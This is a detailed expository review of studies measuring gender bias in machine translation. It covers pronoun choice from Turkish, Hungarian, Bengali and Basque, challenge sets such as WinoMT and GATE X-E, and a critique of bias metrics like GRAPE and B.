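The adjectives help to separate the masculine default from stereotype. About 83% of the sentences with "she" contained an adjective that the students associated mainly with women, but only 47% of those with "he" contained one associated mainly with men. The other sentences with "he" had neutral adjectives or ones that the students associated with women, so stereotype alone does not explain the choice of "he".

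The main part of the study tested occupations. To avoid machine-made job titles, Ciora and colleagues compared official lists from Turkey and the United States and kept 1,617 occupations found in both. In April 2021, Google Translate wrote "she" for 1.1% of them (about 18 titles), Amazon Translate for 1.2%, Microsoft Translator for 3.8% and SYSTRAN for 5.1%. The occupations that consistently got "she" included nurse, fashion designer and beautician.

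Google's 1.1% is lower than the 2.7% that Prates and colleagues found for Turkish in 2018, but the two studies used different job lists, so the figures do not show that Google Translate became more biased.

The researchers then added an adjective before the job title, an idea they took from Farkas and Németh. "O bir yoğun bakım hemşiresi" became "She is an intensive care unit nurse". When they inserted "çok kötü" (very bad), the translation began with "He". The results for all four systems together were:

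| Adjective | "She" changed to "he" | "He" changed to "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 12.7% | 0.44% |
| Good | 15.0% | 0.39% |
| Bad | 33.5% | 0.05% |
| Very bad | 38.2% | 0.10% |

The figures for "she" rest on fewer than 200 translations, because the systems wrote "she" so rarely. Still, nearly all of the changes went in the same direction. Any extra word may weaken the link between "nurse" and "she", so that the systems return to their default. This cannot be the whole explanation, since "bad" changed more than twice as many pronouns as "good". A tester who used only "o bir ..." would have missed both effects.

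### What happens to "brother" and "sister" in Turkish

Pronoun counts work only for translation into a language with gendered pronouns. Ciora and colleagues also looked for bias in the opposite direction, where the translator can leave gender out. Google translated "My brother is a soccer player" into Turkish with "kardeş" (sibling), but "My sister is a soccer player" with "kız kardeş" (female sibling). Each translation is acceptable by itself, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them.

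The full test used 120 English sentences about men and 120 about women. Each sentence paired one of four kinds of gendered subject, including brothers and sisters, with a stereotypically masculine or feminine job, description or activity. The four systems left gender unmarked in 47.7% of the translations about men and 25% of those about women.

The 25% came entirely from "yeğen" (niece or nephew), to which the systems never added a gender. With the other three subjects, they marked every woman but left about 30% of the men unmarked.

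The systems dropped a man's gender more often when his job or activity was stereotypically masculine (52.1% of sentences) than when it was stereotypically feminine (43.4%). For example, they left out the gender of young men who were soccer players but kept it for young men who were secretaries. Translations of sentences about women showed no such pattern.

Braun had described the same asymmetry in Turkish itself, where speakers state a woman's gender more readily than a man's. A tester who machine-translates template sentences from English into Turkish may introduce this asymmetry into the test, with gender marked only in the sentences about women.

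### ChatGPT in six languages

In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) tested a new kind of translator, a chat model, using the free version of ChatGPT soon after its release. They reduced 50 of the most common US occupations to single-word titles. Ghosh, a native speaker of Bengali, ran the Bengali sentences in new sessions on ten different days. Native speakers of Persian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish helped prepare the other sentences, which the researchers ran only once.

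| Language | "He" | "She" | "He/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Persian | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

The Bengali row adds up to 46 because four occupations (janitor, chef, nutritionist and salesperson) did not always get the same pronoun. All the variation occurred in the first three days. ChatGPT sometimes wrote "he/she", as it did for "lawyer" and "officer" in Bengali, but never singular "they".

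ChatGPT wrote "she" for 16% of the Turkish occupations, while the systems in the 2021 test reached 5% at most. This difference doesn't show that ChatGPT was less biased, because the overall share of "she" depends heavily on which jobs the tester includes. Nurse, receptionist and hairdresser each make up 2% of a list of 50 common jobs, but less than 0.1% of a list of 1,617 titles. The share is useful for comparing systems only when they translate the same list.

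Using native speakers does not remove every problem with the words. The Bengali list translates "baker" as "bekar", which usually means "unemployed". ChatGPT also sometimes misinterpreted a job title, and the researchers corrected it before continuing.

Ghosh and Caliskan then tried a longer Bengali template in which a person wakes up, does one of eight morning activities, goes to work and has one of eight jobs, for 64 texts in all. When the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT wrote "she" for every job, including doctor and engineer. With the other activities, such as eating breakfast or brushing teeth, the pronoun depended on the job, and ChatGPT again used "he" for doctors.

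An activity could therefore outweigh an occupation that had produced "he" in the short frame, but the activity always came first in these texts. ChatGPT had to choose a pronoun for the opening sentence and may have kept it when it reached the job. The researchers acknowledge that the order probably affected the results and suggest testing the reverse. "She" for someone who reads is also surprising, because Google Translate turned the Hungarian sentence about reading into "He reads."

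Bengali pronouns mark respect but not gender. In sentences about ten occupations and roles with separate masculine and feminine forms, ChatGPT translated "he" as the respectful "tini" and "she" as the ordinary "se". Counting English pronouns cannot detect this difference. ChatGPT also mistook the singular "they" in sentences such as "They are a doctor" for a plural, for all 50 occupations on all ten days.

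OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since then, so the numbers may not hold for current versions.

### Later tests

More recent studies often use more varied sentences, and their results take more work to count. Murillo and colleagues translated 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French, where the article or the ending of a noun can show gender. They used the language model Claude to find the job title in each translation, then classified its gender by the article or, if necessary, the ending. When they checked 100 sentences by hand, Claude had extracted the occupations correctly 95.5% of the time. Claude was also one of the translators they tested, so it extracted job titles from its own translations.

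*Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation* (Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal, 2024) departs further from the fixed frame. It takes Turkish sentences without a subject pronoun from film subtitles, because people drop the pronoun more often in speech than in formal writing. The sentences express anger, pride, fear, joy, sadness or shame instead of naming a job. In one example, ChatGPT made a crying person a woman and a very angry person a man.

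Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Gemini all showed gender bias in this test, although the chat models did better when the context was clearer. Subtitles are closer to what people really translate than templates like "o bir ..." are. But two lines from different films differ in many words, so a tester can no longer be sure which word changed the pronoun.

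## Comparing the output with the labour market

Researchers can count pronouns to see which one a system favours, but to call the output biased, they first have to decide what an unbiased system would have written. Google Translate wrote "he" for 58.9% of the job titles that Prates and colleagues tested. That is too many if men and women should appear equally often, but it may look reasonable when compared with the American workforce, because nearly half of the titles came from production, construction, repair and transport, where most workers are men.

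### Four definitions of bias

Some researchers hold that when a sentence supports neither pronoun, a system should write "he" and "she" equally often, and they count any departure from 50:50 as bias. Others compare the pronouns with the workforce and call a system biased if its shares of "he" and "she" differ from the shares of men and women who do the job. Researchers can also compare the output with the gender that most people associate with the job. All three approaches need a reference distribution, the shares of men and women against which the researcher measures the output. Google's 2020 definition does not need one, because it counts as bias any gender in the translation that the source does not specify.

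These definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same output. Imagine an occupation in which 70% of the workers are women, although most people picture a man. A system translates 100 sentences about such workers from Turkish:

| Output | Even split | Workforce | Public perception | Unsupported gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "he" | biased | biased | unbiased | biased |
| 70 "she", 30 "he" | biased | unbiased | biased | biased |
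| 50 "she", 50 "he" | unbiased | biased | biased | biased |
| 100 singular "they" | nothing to compare | nothing to compare | nothing to compare | unbiased |

The definitions also differ on whether a single sentence can be biased. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, argue that it cannot. A system translating "the actor" into French can validly choose either the masculine "l'acteur" or the feminine "l'actrice", so they see bias only when the system keeps making the same choice. Under Google's definition, a single "he is a doctor" is already biased, and a "she is a doctor" in the next translation is a second biased sentence that does not balance the first.

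Most systems do very badly by that standard. In Zahraei's test, Google Translate wrote "he" in 75.33% of cases and "she" in 19.48%, so at least 94.8% of its translations contained an unsupported gender. GPT-4 chose a neutral pronoun in only 2.5% of cases in a smaller test set. A version of mBART trained further on examples from the same collection did so in 93.37%. But the definition ignores which gender a system chooses, so Google Translate would have scored the same if it had written "she" four times as often as "he".

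Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues scored the same translations against both an even split and the workforce. They gave six systems 9,805 short English texts, each mentioning a worker without revealing the person's gender, to translate into French and Greek. Their measure, called GRAPE, is

GRAPE = (p − r) / r

where p is the share of translations with a given gender and r is that gender's share in the reference distribution. A score of 0 means that the two shares match, and 1 means that the system used the gender twice as often as the reference would predict.

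For masculine forms in Greek, Google Translate scored 0.97 against an even split and 0.72 against Greek employment figures. In French the scores were 0.92 and 0.89. The French scores are close because men made up about 51% of the French reference distribution, which is nearly an even split. The two standards diverge for individual jobs. For example, more than 90% of French administrative secretaries are women. A system that always used the feminine for this job would score 1 for feminine forms against an even split, but no more than 0.11 against the workforce. Most of the systems used the masculine over 80% of the time, far more than either standard would predict.

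### American employment figures

Prates and colleagues used the share of men and women in the workforce as their standard. They assumed that a translation tool "should reflect at most the inequality existent in society", since it learns from text that society produces. They therefore accepted an uneven split as long as Google Translate did not overstate the share of men in a job. The standard sets no limit on overstating the share of women, so a system that wrote "she" for everybody would pass.

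The table of occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also listed the share of women in each job with more than 50,000 workers. For smaller jobs, the researchers used the share for the whole category, such as production or sales. Averaged over all the job titles, women made up 35.94% of the workers, but only 11.76% of the translations had a female pronoun. A statistical test showed that the gap was almost certainly not due to chance.

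The exact size of this gap is uncertain. The 11.76% is a share of all translations, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among translations with "he" or "she", the female share was 16.6%. Another table in the paper gives women's overall share of the jobs as 41.3%, not 35.94%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both figures for women's share are averages over job titles, not workers, and the many production titles, with 28.9% women, lower both. But Google Translate's female share is far below women's share of the jobs even when 16.6% is compared with 35.94%.

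The result depends much more on the source language. Of the translations from Finnish and Hungarian, 34.4% and 34.3% had a female pronoun, close to the 35.94% of workers who were women. Excluding translations without a recognizable pronoun raises the shares to about 38% and 37%, slightly above the workforce figure. Judged by averages alone, Google Translate was unbiased when translating from Finnish, even though it assigned pronouns to jobs by stereotype, because averages do not show which jobs got "she".

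A researcher can check for this by comparing the share of women in each job with the share of female pronouns in the translations. Prates and colleagues concluded that the two shares were not correlated, but their own tables give a correlation of about 0.75 across the 22 broad job categories, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Healthcare support, for example, had 87.1% women and 25.0% female pronouns, while architecture and engineering had 16.2% and 2.3%. The correlation across individual jobs is probably weaker, because averaging over whole categories hides much of the variation between jobs. Still, Google Translate seems to have tended to use female pronouns more often for jobs with more women, while understating the share of women nearly everywhere.

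Translations from Basque also correlate with employment figures but favour masculine forms. Murillo and colleagues compared the Spanish and French output of 15 systems with figures from the Basque public employment service. For Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, at 0.487, compared with 0.390 for Google Translate and 0.191 for Claude Sonnet 4. The correlation does not measure the preference for masculine forms that all the systems shared, because it stays the same if a system reduces the share of women in every job by the same factor.

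### One fixed answer per occupation

Farkas and Németh object that an ordinary translation program could not match either an even split or the proportions of the workforce. A program that always translates the same sentence the same way uses one pronoun for each occupation. If 60% of the people in a job are women, the program can write "she" every time or "he" every time, but it cannot write "she" 60% of the time, or half the time for an even split.

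This objection weakens the comparison with American employment. If every job had 36% women, a system could never write "she" and still make no avoidable errors. In the actual list, women are the majority in nine of the 22 categories, which contain 285 of the 1,019 titles. A program that chose the majority pronoun for each category would write "she" for about 28% of the titles. By this rough estimate, having to give one fixed answer accounts for a third of the gap between 35.94% and 11.76%, and Google Translate's bias toward "he" has to account for the rest.

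Current systems roughly fit the assumption that an occupation always gets the same gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested each of 436 occupations in about 22 texts, ranging from short statements to news reports. On average, the systems gave 293 of the occupations the same gender in every text, and only about 30 had a nearly even split. A chat model that samples its words could vary more, and a program that shows two translations does not have to choose a gender.

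Farkas and Németh therefore compare a system with the best fixed answer instead of a perfect match. Their score is

B = (Et − E0) / E0

where Et is the share of people in the job for whom the system's pronoun is wrong, and E0 is the smallest error that any fixed pronoun could have. In a job with 60% women, "he" is wrong for 60% of the people and "she" for 40%. A system that writes "he" has an Et of 0.6, while E0 is 0.4, so B is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.4, or 0.5. The system makes 50% more errors than necessary. If it writes "she", B is 0.

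Google Translate wrote "he" for "statistician", one of the occupations in the study, although 73% of statisticians in the Hungarian data were women. The score is (0.73 − 0.27) / 0.27, or about 1.7, which means that "he" is wrong about 2.7 times as often as the best fixed answer, "she", would be.

In the preprint, Farkas and Németh called a program that always picks the majority pronoun an "optimal" translator. In the version published in 2022, they renamed it a "real-world oriented" translator and changed the title to match, but left the findings in the abstract unchanged. The new name is more accurate, since the program is optimal only for someone who accepts the workforce as the standard and wants as few wrong pronouns as possible.

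### The Hungarian results

In April 2020, Farkas and Németh translated Hungarian sentences naming 742 occupations into English with Google Translate. They compared the pronouns in the translations with the Hungarian census, American employment statistics and a survey in which 1,000 Hungarian adults judged whether jobs were masculine or feminine.

For 35% of the occupations, Google Translate chose a pronoun that did not match the majority gender in the census. In 77% of these mismatches, it wrote "he" for a job that mostly women do. Mismatches occurred for 67% of the jobs with a female majority and 14% of those with a male majority. The researchers described this as bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

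These percentages imply that women were the majority in about 40% of the occupations, so a program that wrote "he" for every job would have chosen the wrong pronoun for about 40% of them. Google Translate chose the wrong one for 35%, so its associations between particular jobs and women made it only slightly better at guessing the majority than always writing "he". It wrote "she" for roughly a fifth of the occupations, about half as many as had a female majority.

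When Farkas and Németh used American statistics instead, the share of mismatches rose from 35% to 44%, although the translations were the same. There are reasons to use either country's statistics. A Hungarian sentence is more likely to be about someone who works in Hungary, but the program learned to write "he" and "she" from English sentences that came from many countries, including the United States. Some of the increase may come from matching Hungarian job titles to American categories that divide the work differently.

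The survey covered 100 of the jobs. Google Translate's pronoun differed from the workforce majority in 30% of these, but from public perception in only 20%. At least ten of the 100 jobs must therefore have a majority that differs from what most respondents believed, and in those jobs the pronoun tended to match the respondents' mistaken belief. This makes sense for a program that has learned from text, since writers rely on what they imagine people to be like as well as on personal knowledge. However, the difference comes from a small number of jobs, and perception matches employment in most of the others.

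Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found a similar pattern with other languages and newer systems. The output correlated slightly but consistently more with stereotypes than with employment. They measured stereotypes with ratings of 129 occupations that the psychologist Eva Shinar published in 1975. Ratings that old show what people think today less reliably than the Hungarian survey does, so the closer match could also mean that the systems reflect old texts.

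Public perception is an odd standard for bias, because a system that reproduced every popular stereotype would score perfectly. Farkas and Németh's comparison is more useful as evidence of where the pronouns come from. If the output is closer to people's beliefs than to the employment figures, a more equal balance of men and women in jobs will not be enough to correct it until people also write differently.

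The researchers then added adjectives to the sentences to see whether a description could change the pronoun, and found that the occupation had a greater effect than the adjective. That fits with the Turkish experiment by Ciora and colleagues, in which even "very bad" left most of the pronouns unchanged. This makes it easier to compare translations with employment data, since governments count workers by occupation and not by how good they are at their jobs.

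### Problems with the score

Although B is easy to interpret for one occupation, it becomes very large when almost everyone in a job has the same gender. If a system picks the pronoun of the smaller group, and m is that group's share of the workers, then Et is 1 − m and E0 is m. The score becomes (1 − 2m) / m, or 1/m − 2, which has no upper limit:

| Share of the smaller group | Errors if the system uses that group's pronoun | Avoidable errors | B |
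|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 27% | 73% | 46% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 8 |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 98 |
| 0.57% | 99.43% | 98.86% | 173.4 |

The last row corresponds to the highest score in Farkas and Németh's results, 173.44. Between the third row and the last, the share of people who get the wrong pronoun rises by less than ten percentage points, but B becomes more than 20 times as large. Tiny changes in the workforce can also change the score a lot. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, the score would be about 165 if six belonged to the smaller group and about 81 if twelve did. If none did, the formula would divide by zero.

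An average of such scores would depend mostly on a few very segregated jobs. The median, 1.01, is more informative. Since most occupations scored zero, this must be the median of the mismatched ones. It corresponds to a job in which about two-thirds of the workers are of one gender and the system chose the other. It would be simpler to report Et − E0, the share of avoidable errors, which cannot exceed 1.

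GRAPE has the same weakness, because it also divides by a share that can be close to zero. If a system always uses the gender of the smaller group, its GRAPE score for that gender is exactly B + 1. In the study by Murillo and colleagues, "housekeeper" had the highest masculine score in Spanish, at 23.4, while "hairdresser" scored 5.9. In the Basque figures, women make up 96.5% of housekeepers and 86.2% of hairdressers. Calculating back from the scores gives masculine forms for about 85% of the housekeepers and about 95% of the hairdressers. "Housekeeper" thus scored much higher even though the systems used masculine forms for it less often.

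At the other end of the scale, B is zero, a perfect score, when a system assigns every job to its majority gender, even if that majority is only 51%. Many people would call this output stereotyped, since all the engineers could be men and all the teachers women. B does not penalise the loss of female engineers and male teachers, on the grounds that this amplification is unavoidable when each job gets only one answer.

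If 70% of the people in a job are men and a system always writes "he", B is 0, but the masculine GRAPE score is (1 − 0.7) / 0.7, or about 0.43. With 51% men, the GRAPE score would be 0.96, close to that of a system that uses "he" twice as often as it should. The drawback of GRAPE is that a program that always uses the same pronoun for a job cannot score zero unless everyone in the job has the same gender. B is therefore better for finding the pronouns that such a program could have guessed more accurately, and GRAPE is better for measuring how far its translations misrepresent the proportions of men and women in the job.

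## Challenge sets with fuller sentences

A frame such as "o bir ..." gives no clue to a person's gender, so a template test cannot show whether a system would use one. To find out, researchers need a challenge set, a collection of sentences that tests one difficulty rather than general translation quality. Some sets include a clue such as "her" in each sentence, and researchers check whether the translation agrees with it. Other sets leave gender open, and researchers record what the system writes. A set can also list several correct translations of each sentence, so researchers can check whether a system can produce them all.

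### Sentences with a right answer

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences for testing translation into languages with gendered nouns. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation."

The doctor is the person who wants help, so "her" refers to the doctor, and the doctor must be a woman. A Spanish translation has to begin with "la doctora", which has a feminine article and ending. "El doctor" is a mistake because it contradicts the English sentence. The nurse's gender is unspecified, so both "la enfermera" and the masculine "el enfermero" are acceptable, and the score doesn't count that word.

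"O bir doktor" leaves gender open, so it doesn't determine whether "he" or "she" is right. A reader can work out the answer in the English sentence, and people agreed about 95% of the time when earlier researchers asked them whom the pronouns in such sentences referred to.

In WinoMT, the pronoun shows that the person is a man in 1,826 sentences and a woman in 1,822, and it is neutral in 240. Half of the gendered sentences fit the stereotype of the job, according to American employment statistics, and half go against it. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) gives the example of a housekeeper, who fits the stereotype as a woman and goes against it as a man.

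Stanovsky and colleagues scored the translations automatically. One program matched the English words to the translated ones to find the word for "doctor", and another read its gender from the article or ending. Native speakers then checked 100 translations for each system and language. They agreed with the programs in 87% of cases on average, and with each other in 90%. Because this method needs no human translations, WinoMT has none to compare a system's output with, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) points out. A translation can therefore get full marks for "la doctora" even if the rest of the sentence is wrong.

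These were the results for Google Translate in 2019. The last two columns are differences in F1, a score out of 100 that falls both when a system uses a gender wrongly and when it fails to use it where it should:

| Target language | Correct gender | Lead of men over women | Lead of stereotypical over non-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
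| Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 11.4 |

A system that ignored the pronoun would get about 47% of the sentences right, whether it always chose the masculine, always followed the stereotype or chose at random, because it would be right in half of the gendered sentences and wrong in the neutral ones. Google Translate did only somewhat better than this in four languages and barely better in Arabic. The scores below 47% probably include words whose gender the scoring program could not identify, such as Italian nouns after "l'", an article used for both genders.

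The other systems also did better when the person fitted the stereotype. The highest score in any language was Microsoft Translator's 74.1% for German.

Stanovsky and colleagues then added a stereotyped adjective to every job title, "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. For example, in "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", it had made the baker male ("el panadero") even though it translated "she" as "ella". After they added "pretty" before "baker", it wrote "la panadera".

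Machine translation can also get a person's gender wrong when the noun itself marks it. German job titles usually have separate masculine and feminine forms, and *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) introduces a German version of WinoMT with 288 sentences. In one of the paper's examples, the German grammar clearly marks the person's gender, but Google Translate still uses the masculine.

### The same sentences without the clue

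Murillo and colleagues translated WinoMT into Basque, which has no separate words for "he" and "she", so the sentences lost the pronoun clue to the person's gender. Sentences that had differed only in "his" and "her" became identical, and 1,827 remained after the researchers removed the duplicates. In these, either a masculine or a feminine translation of the job title could be correct. The Basque set can therefore measure only which gender a system prefers, while the English set measures accuracy.

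The researchers first made a glossary of 78 occupations, because some American jobs have no exact Basque equivalent. GPT-4o drafted the sentences, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They also fixed illogical sentences from the original and changed details such as currencies and emergency numbers to suit the Basque Country.

They then had 15 systems translate the set into Spanish, and 14 of them into French. These are the correlations between the gender shares in the translations and the Basque employment figures from July 2025:

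| System | Type | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general language model | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | translation model | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | language model adapted to Basque | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | online service | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| MADLAD-400 3B | translation model | 0.385 | 0.195 |
| HiTZ | translation model | 0.369 | not tested |
| Batua | online service | 0.320 | 0.280 |
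| Itzuli | online service | 0.284 | 0.258 |
| SalamandraTA 7B | language model tuned for translation | 0.276 | 0.354 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | language model adapted to Basque | 0.270 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | general language model | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Elia | online service | 0.246 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general language model | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | general language model | 0.191 | 0.166 |
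| Llama 3.1 8B | general language model | 0.066 | 0.158 |

Even GPT-5's correlation is moderate. Squaring 0.487 gives about 0.24, so employment accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between jobs in its Spanish translations. The estimate is also imprecise because it covers only 78 occupations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.64, which includes the correlations of the next six systems in the table. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to attribute to chance.

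The newer models were not consistently closer to the employment figures. NLLB-200, a translation model from 2022, came closer than Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, both from 2025. Latxa is Llama with further training on Basque, which seems to have raised the correlation. For Spanish, it was 0.409 for the larger Latxa and 0.215 for the Llama model of the same size. Whether a higher correlation is better depends on the standard, since anyone who wants an even split would prefer a system whose choices were unrelated to who does the job.

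GPT-5 might also do better in ordinary use, because the researchers set its reasoning effort to minimal, which allowed it little reasoning before translating a sentence.

#### Which jobs became masculine

All the systems leaned masculine, but the correlations do not capture this, so Murillo and colleagues also used GRAPE, which compares the share of an occupation's translations that are masculine with the share of workers in that occupation who are men. The paper reports the lean by occupation and does not give an overall masculine share for each system, so readers cannot use it to rank GPT-5, Claude and Google Translate by how often they used the masculine overall.

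For housekeepers, nearly all of whom are women, the Spanish translations by Claude Sonnet 4, Elia and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp were furthest from the real proportions of women and men. Those by GPT-5, NLLB-200 and the larger Latxa model came closer. Receptionists are 89.3% women, but the average GRAPE score of 7.7 for that job implies that about 93% of the Spanish translations were masculine. The score for cashiers, 6.9, would imply 104%, so at least one of the published figures for that job must be wrong.

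Tailors are 92.7% women, and their score of 12.4 implies masculine forms in about 98% of the Spanish translations. But Stanovsky and colleagues had listed "sastre", the Spanish word for a tailor, among the job titles without a feminine form, so the high score may reflect Spanish vocabulary more than a system's association of the job with men.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticizes a challenge set for quality estimation programs. The set gives two translations of each English text, meant to differ only in the gender of the job title and the words that agree with it. Icelandic rarely allows such pairs because most of its job titles are masculine. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 381 of 394 Icelandic occupation terms were masculine, eight were feminine and five were neuter. The masculine titles are grammatically correct for women too, so they reveal little about bias.

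Nurse was the only occupation that several systems translated mainly with the feminine. Even then, they used feminine forms only 18% more often in Spanish and 16% more often in French than the employment figures would predict. Most of the larger feminine scores came from mistakes or ambiguous words. For example, MADLAD-400 often translated "ertzain", a Basque police officer, as "la Ertzaintza", the grammatically feminine name of the police force.

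Murillo and colleagues also tested translation into Basque, where a system does not have to choose a gender but might still translate sentences about men better. They made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from news, travel and children's texts. Most differences in quality were not statistically significant. Batua translated the masculine versions better from Spanish, while Claude Sonnet 4 and NLLB-200 translated the feminine versions better from English by one of the two measures.

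### Two people and one pronoun

Zahraei and the computer scientist Ali Emami tested translation into English. An English "he" shows more clearly that the system has chosen a man than a masculine noun does in Spanish or French. Their set has 3,950 short texts, with versions in Persian, Turkish, Indonesian, Finnish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Each text introduces a man and a woman and then uses a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either.

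In 1,567 of the texts, the context shows which person the pronoun refers to. For example, "Sophie is a vegan and Jack loves barbecue" is followed by a sentence about somebody who never eats meat, so the correct pronoun is "she". In the other 2,383, the context doesn't show which person is meant. Of these, 1,593 involve something people may associate with one gender, such as winning a Nobel Prize, and 790 involve something neutral, such as buying a hat.

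These were the scores of three systems on the test texts with a clue. The last is mBART after further training on similar examples:

| Source language | GPT-4 | Google Translate | mBART with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 90.7% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Indonesian | 90.3% | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| Persian | 89.2% | 57.6% | 84.8% |
| Estonian | 88.4% | 59.2% | 80.6% |
| Turkish | 84.4% | 52.0% | 78.6% |
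| Azerbaijani | 82.2% | 54.4% | 71.6% |

A program that always wrote "he" would have scored about 52%. Google Translate scored 55.5% over the full set and wrote "he" in 85.2% of the texts with a clue, so it made little use of the context. GPT-4 usually chose correctly.

Some translation models scored far below 50% because they left out part of the text. The larger of two NLLB-200 models in this test did so in 32.6% of the texts with a clue. A typical omission was the second half of "Anna is a nurse and Christopher is a chef; she works at a hospital." The clue in that example is also weaker than the answer key implies, because chefs also work at hospitals.

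The answers also depend on names. Zahraei and Emami treat Sophie as a woman and Jack as a man, whereas Rarrick and colleagues would accept either pronoun for both. Most readers would probably side with Zahraei and Emami here, because the text contrasts two people and only the names show which pronoun belongs to whom.

#### When "one" is the only correct answer

For the texts without a clue, the answer key accepts only "one", as in "Laura and Mike went shopping. One bought a hat." Zahraei and Emami rejected "they" because it could refer to both people. By this standard, GPT-4 was right in less than 5% of these texts in every language, and Google Translate in less than 4%.

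These scores slightly understate how well the systems did. GPT-4 wrote "they" in about 13% of the open texts, and some of those translations may have used it for one person. If all of them had counted as correct, its score would still have been about 16%. "One" also sounds odd in a translation such as "Pauline is French and Atif is Pakistani. One is compassionate and kind." The original pronoun refers to a particular person, but "one" suggests that the speaker does not know or care which.

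After the extra training, mBART scored between 88% and 96% on the open texts, depending on the language and type of text. The training examples used "one" in exactly this way, so the result shows that a system can learn to avoid choosing a gender, but not that mBART had found the most natural wording. The training slightly lowered its scores on ordinary translation in all six languages.

The pronouns that the systems actually wrote are more informative than their accuracy, because the set separates texts that invite a stereotype from those that do not:

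| Type of open text | Google: "he" | Google: "she" | GPT-4: "he" | GPT-4: "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.2% | 29.1% | 49.9% | 32.4% |
| May invite a stereotype | 75.3% | 19.5% | 60.2% | 22.3% |
| Traits associated with women | 70.6% | 25.5% | 53.2% | 35.0% |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. Google Translate wrote "he" more than twice as often as "she" even when the activity was neutral, which suggests a masculine default. Stereotypes widened the imbalance, but both systems still used "he" more often for kindness, painting and baking. GPT-4 had a weaker default and responded more to traits associated with women.

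The researchers' method may have affected some of the texts. GPT-4 wrote 3,436 of the English originals, and four annotators wrote the other 514. Google Translate then translated them into the six languages, and the annotators corrected the results. In one published example, "brother and sister" became "kardeş ve kızkardeş" in Turkish, which means "sibling and sister". The Indonesian version, "kakak dan adik", means an elder and a younger sibling and does not specify the gender of either. Ciora and colleagues had found the same loss of "brother" in machine translation into Turkish.

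### Several correct versions

An answer key can include more than one of "he", "she", "they" and "one". GATE X-E, the collection by Microsoft researchers that supplied several of the Turkish examples above, lists alternative English versions of the same sentence. This suits a test of whether a program can produce every version correctly, rather than which one it picks first.

Rarrick and colleagues started with translated sentences from OPUS. A program kept those whose English version contained at least one of 79 gendered words, such as "she", "uncle" or "actress". Annotators then chose suitable sentences, marked each person whose gender appeared in the English but not in the source, and wrote the alternative translations. According to *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, the annotators were native speakers of the source languages with advanced degrees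 in linguistics or a related field, and a second annotator reviewed the work on each language.

The alternatives are feminine, masculine and, where possible, neutral. The annotators left out the neutral version if English had no ordinary word for it. "Nibling", for example, can mean a niece or nephew, but few people use it. If a sentence had two people of open gender, the annotators also wrote the mixed combinations.

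| Source language | Sentences | Nobody's gender open | One person's | Two people's | Three people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 1,429 | 300 | 900 | 225 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 1,308 | 264 | 848 | 192 | 4 |
| Finnish | 1,832 | 502 | 1,164 | 161 | 5 |
| Persian | 1,259 | 264 | 869 | 124 | 2 |

The sentences that leave nobody's gender open are negative cases, for which a program should offer no alternative. The Turkish "Annem zaten kararını verdi" means "My mom has already made her decision", so offering "his decision" would introduce a mistake. Without such cases, a program could get a perfect score by changing every gendered word it found.

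Between 237 and 271 sentences per language combine an open gender with a fixed one, as in the earlier example of the father's will. A program rewriting "His father left him the house in his will" in the feminine has to change "His" and "him" but keep "his will", which refers to the father.

In rare cases, the English translation leaves out the source's gender clue entirely. A Turkish sentence about a man ("adam") playing the piano while a woman ("kadın") watches television can become "He plays piano while she watches tv" if the reader already knows the two people. Someone who read only the English would conclude that the source didn't specify either person's gender, as is usual for pronouns translated from Turkish, but here the Turkish nouns specify both.

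Rarrick and colleagues used the set to test programs that change the gender in a finished translation. They checked whether each program's version matched the annotators' version exactly. Researchers can score programs this way because a correct alternative may differ from the original translation by only one or two words.

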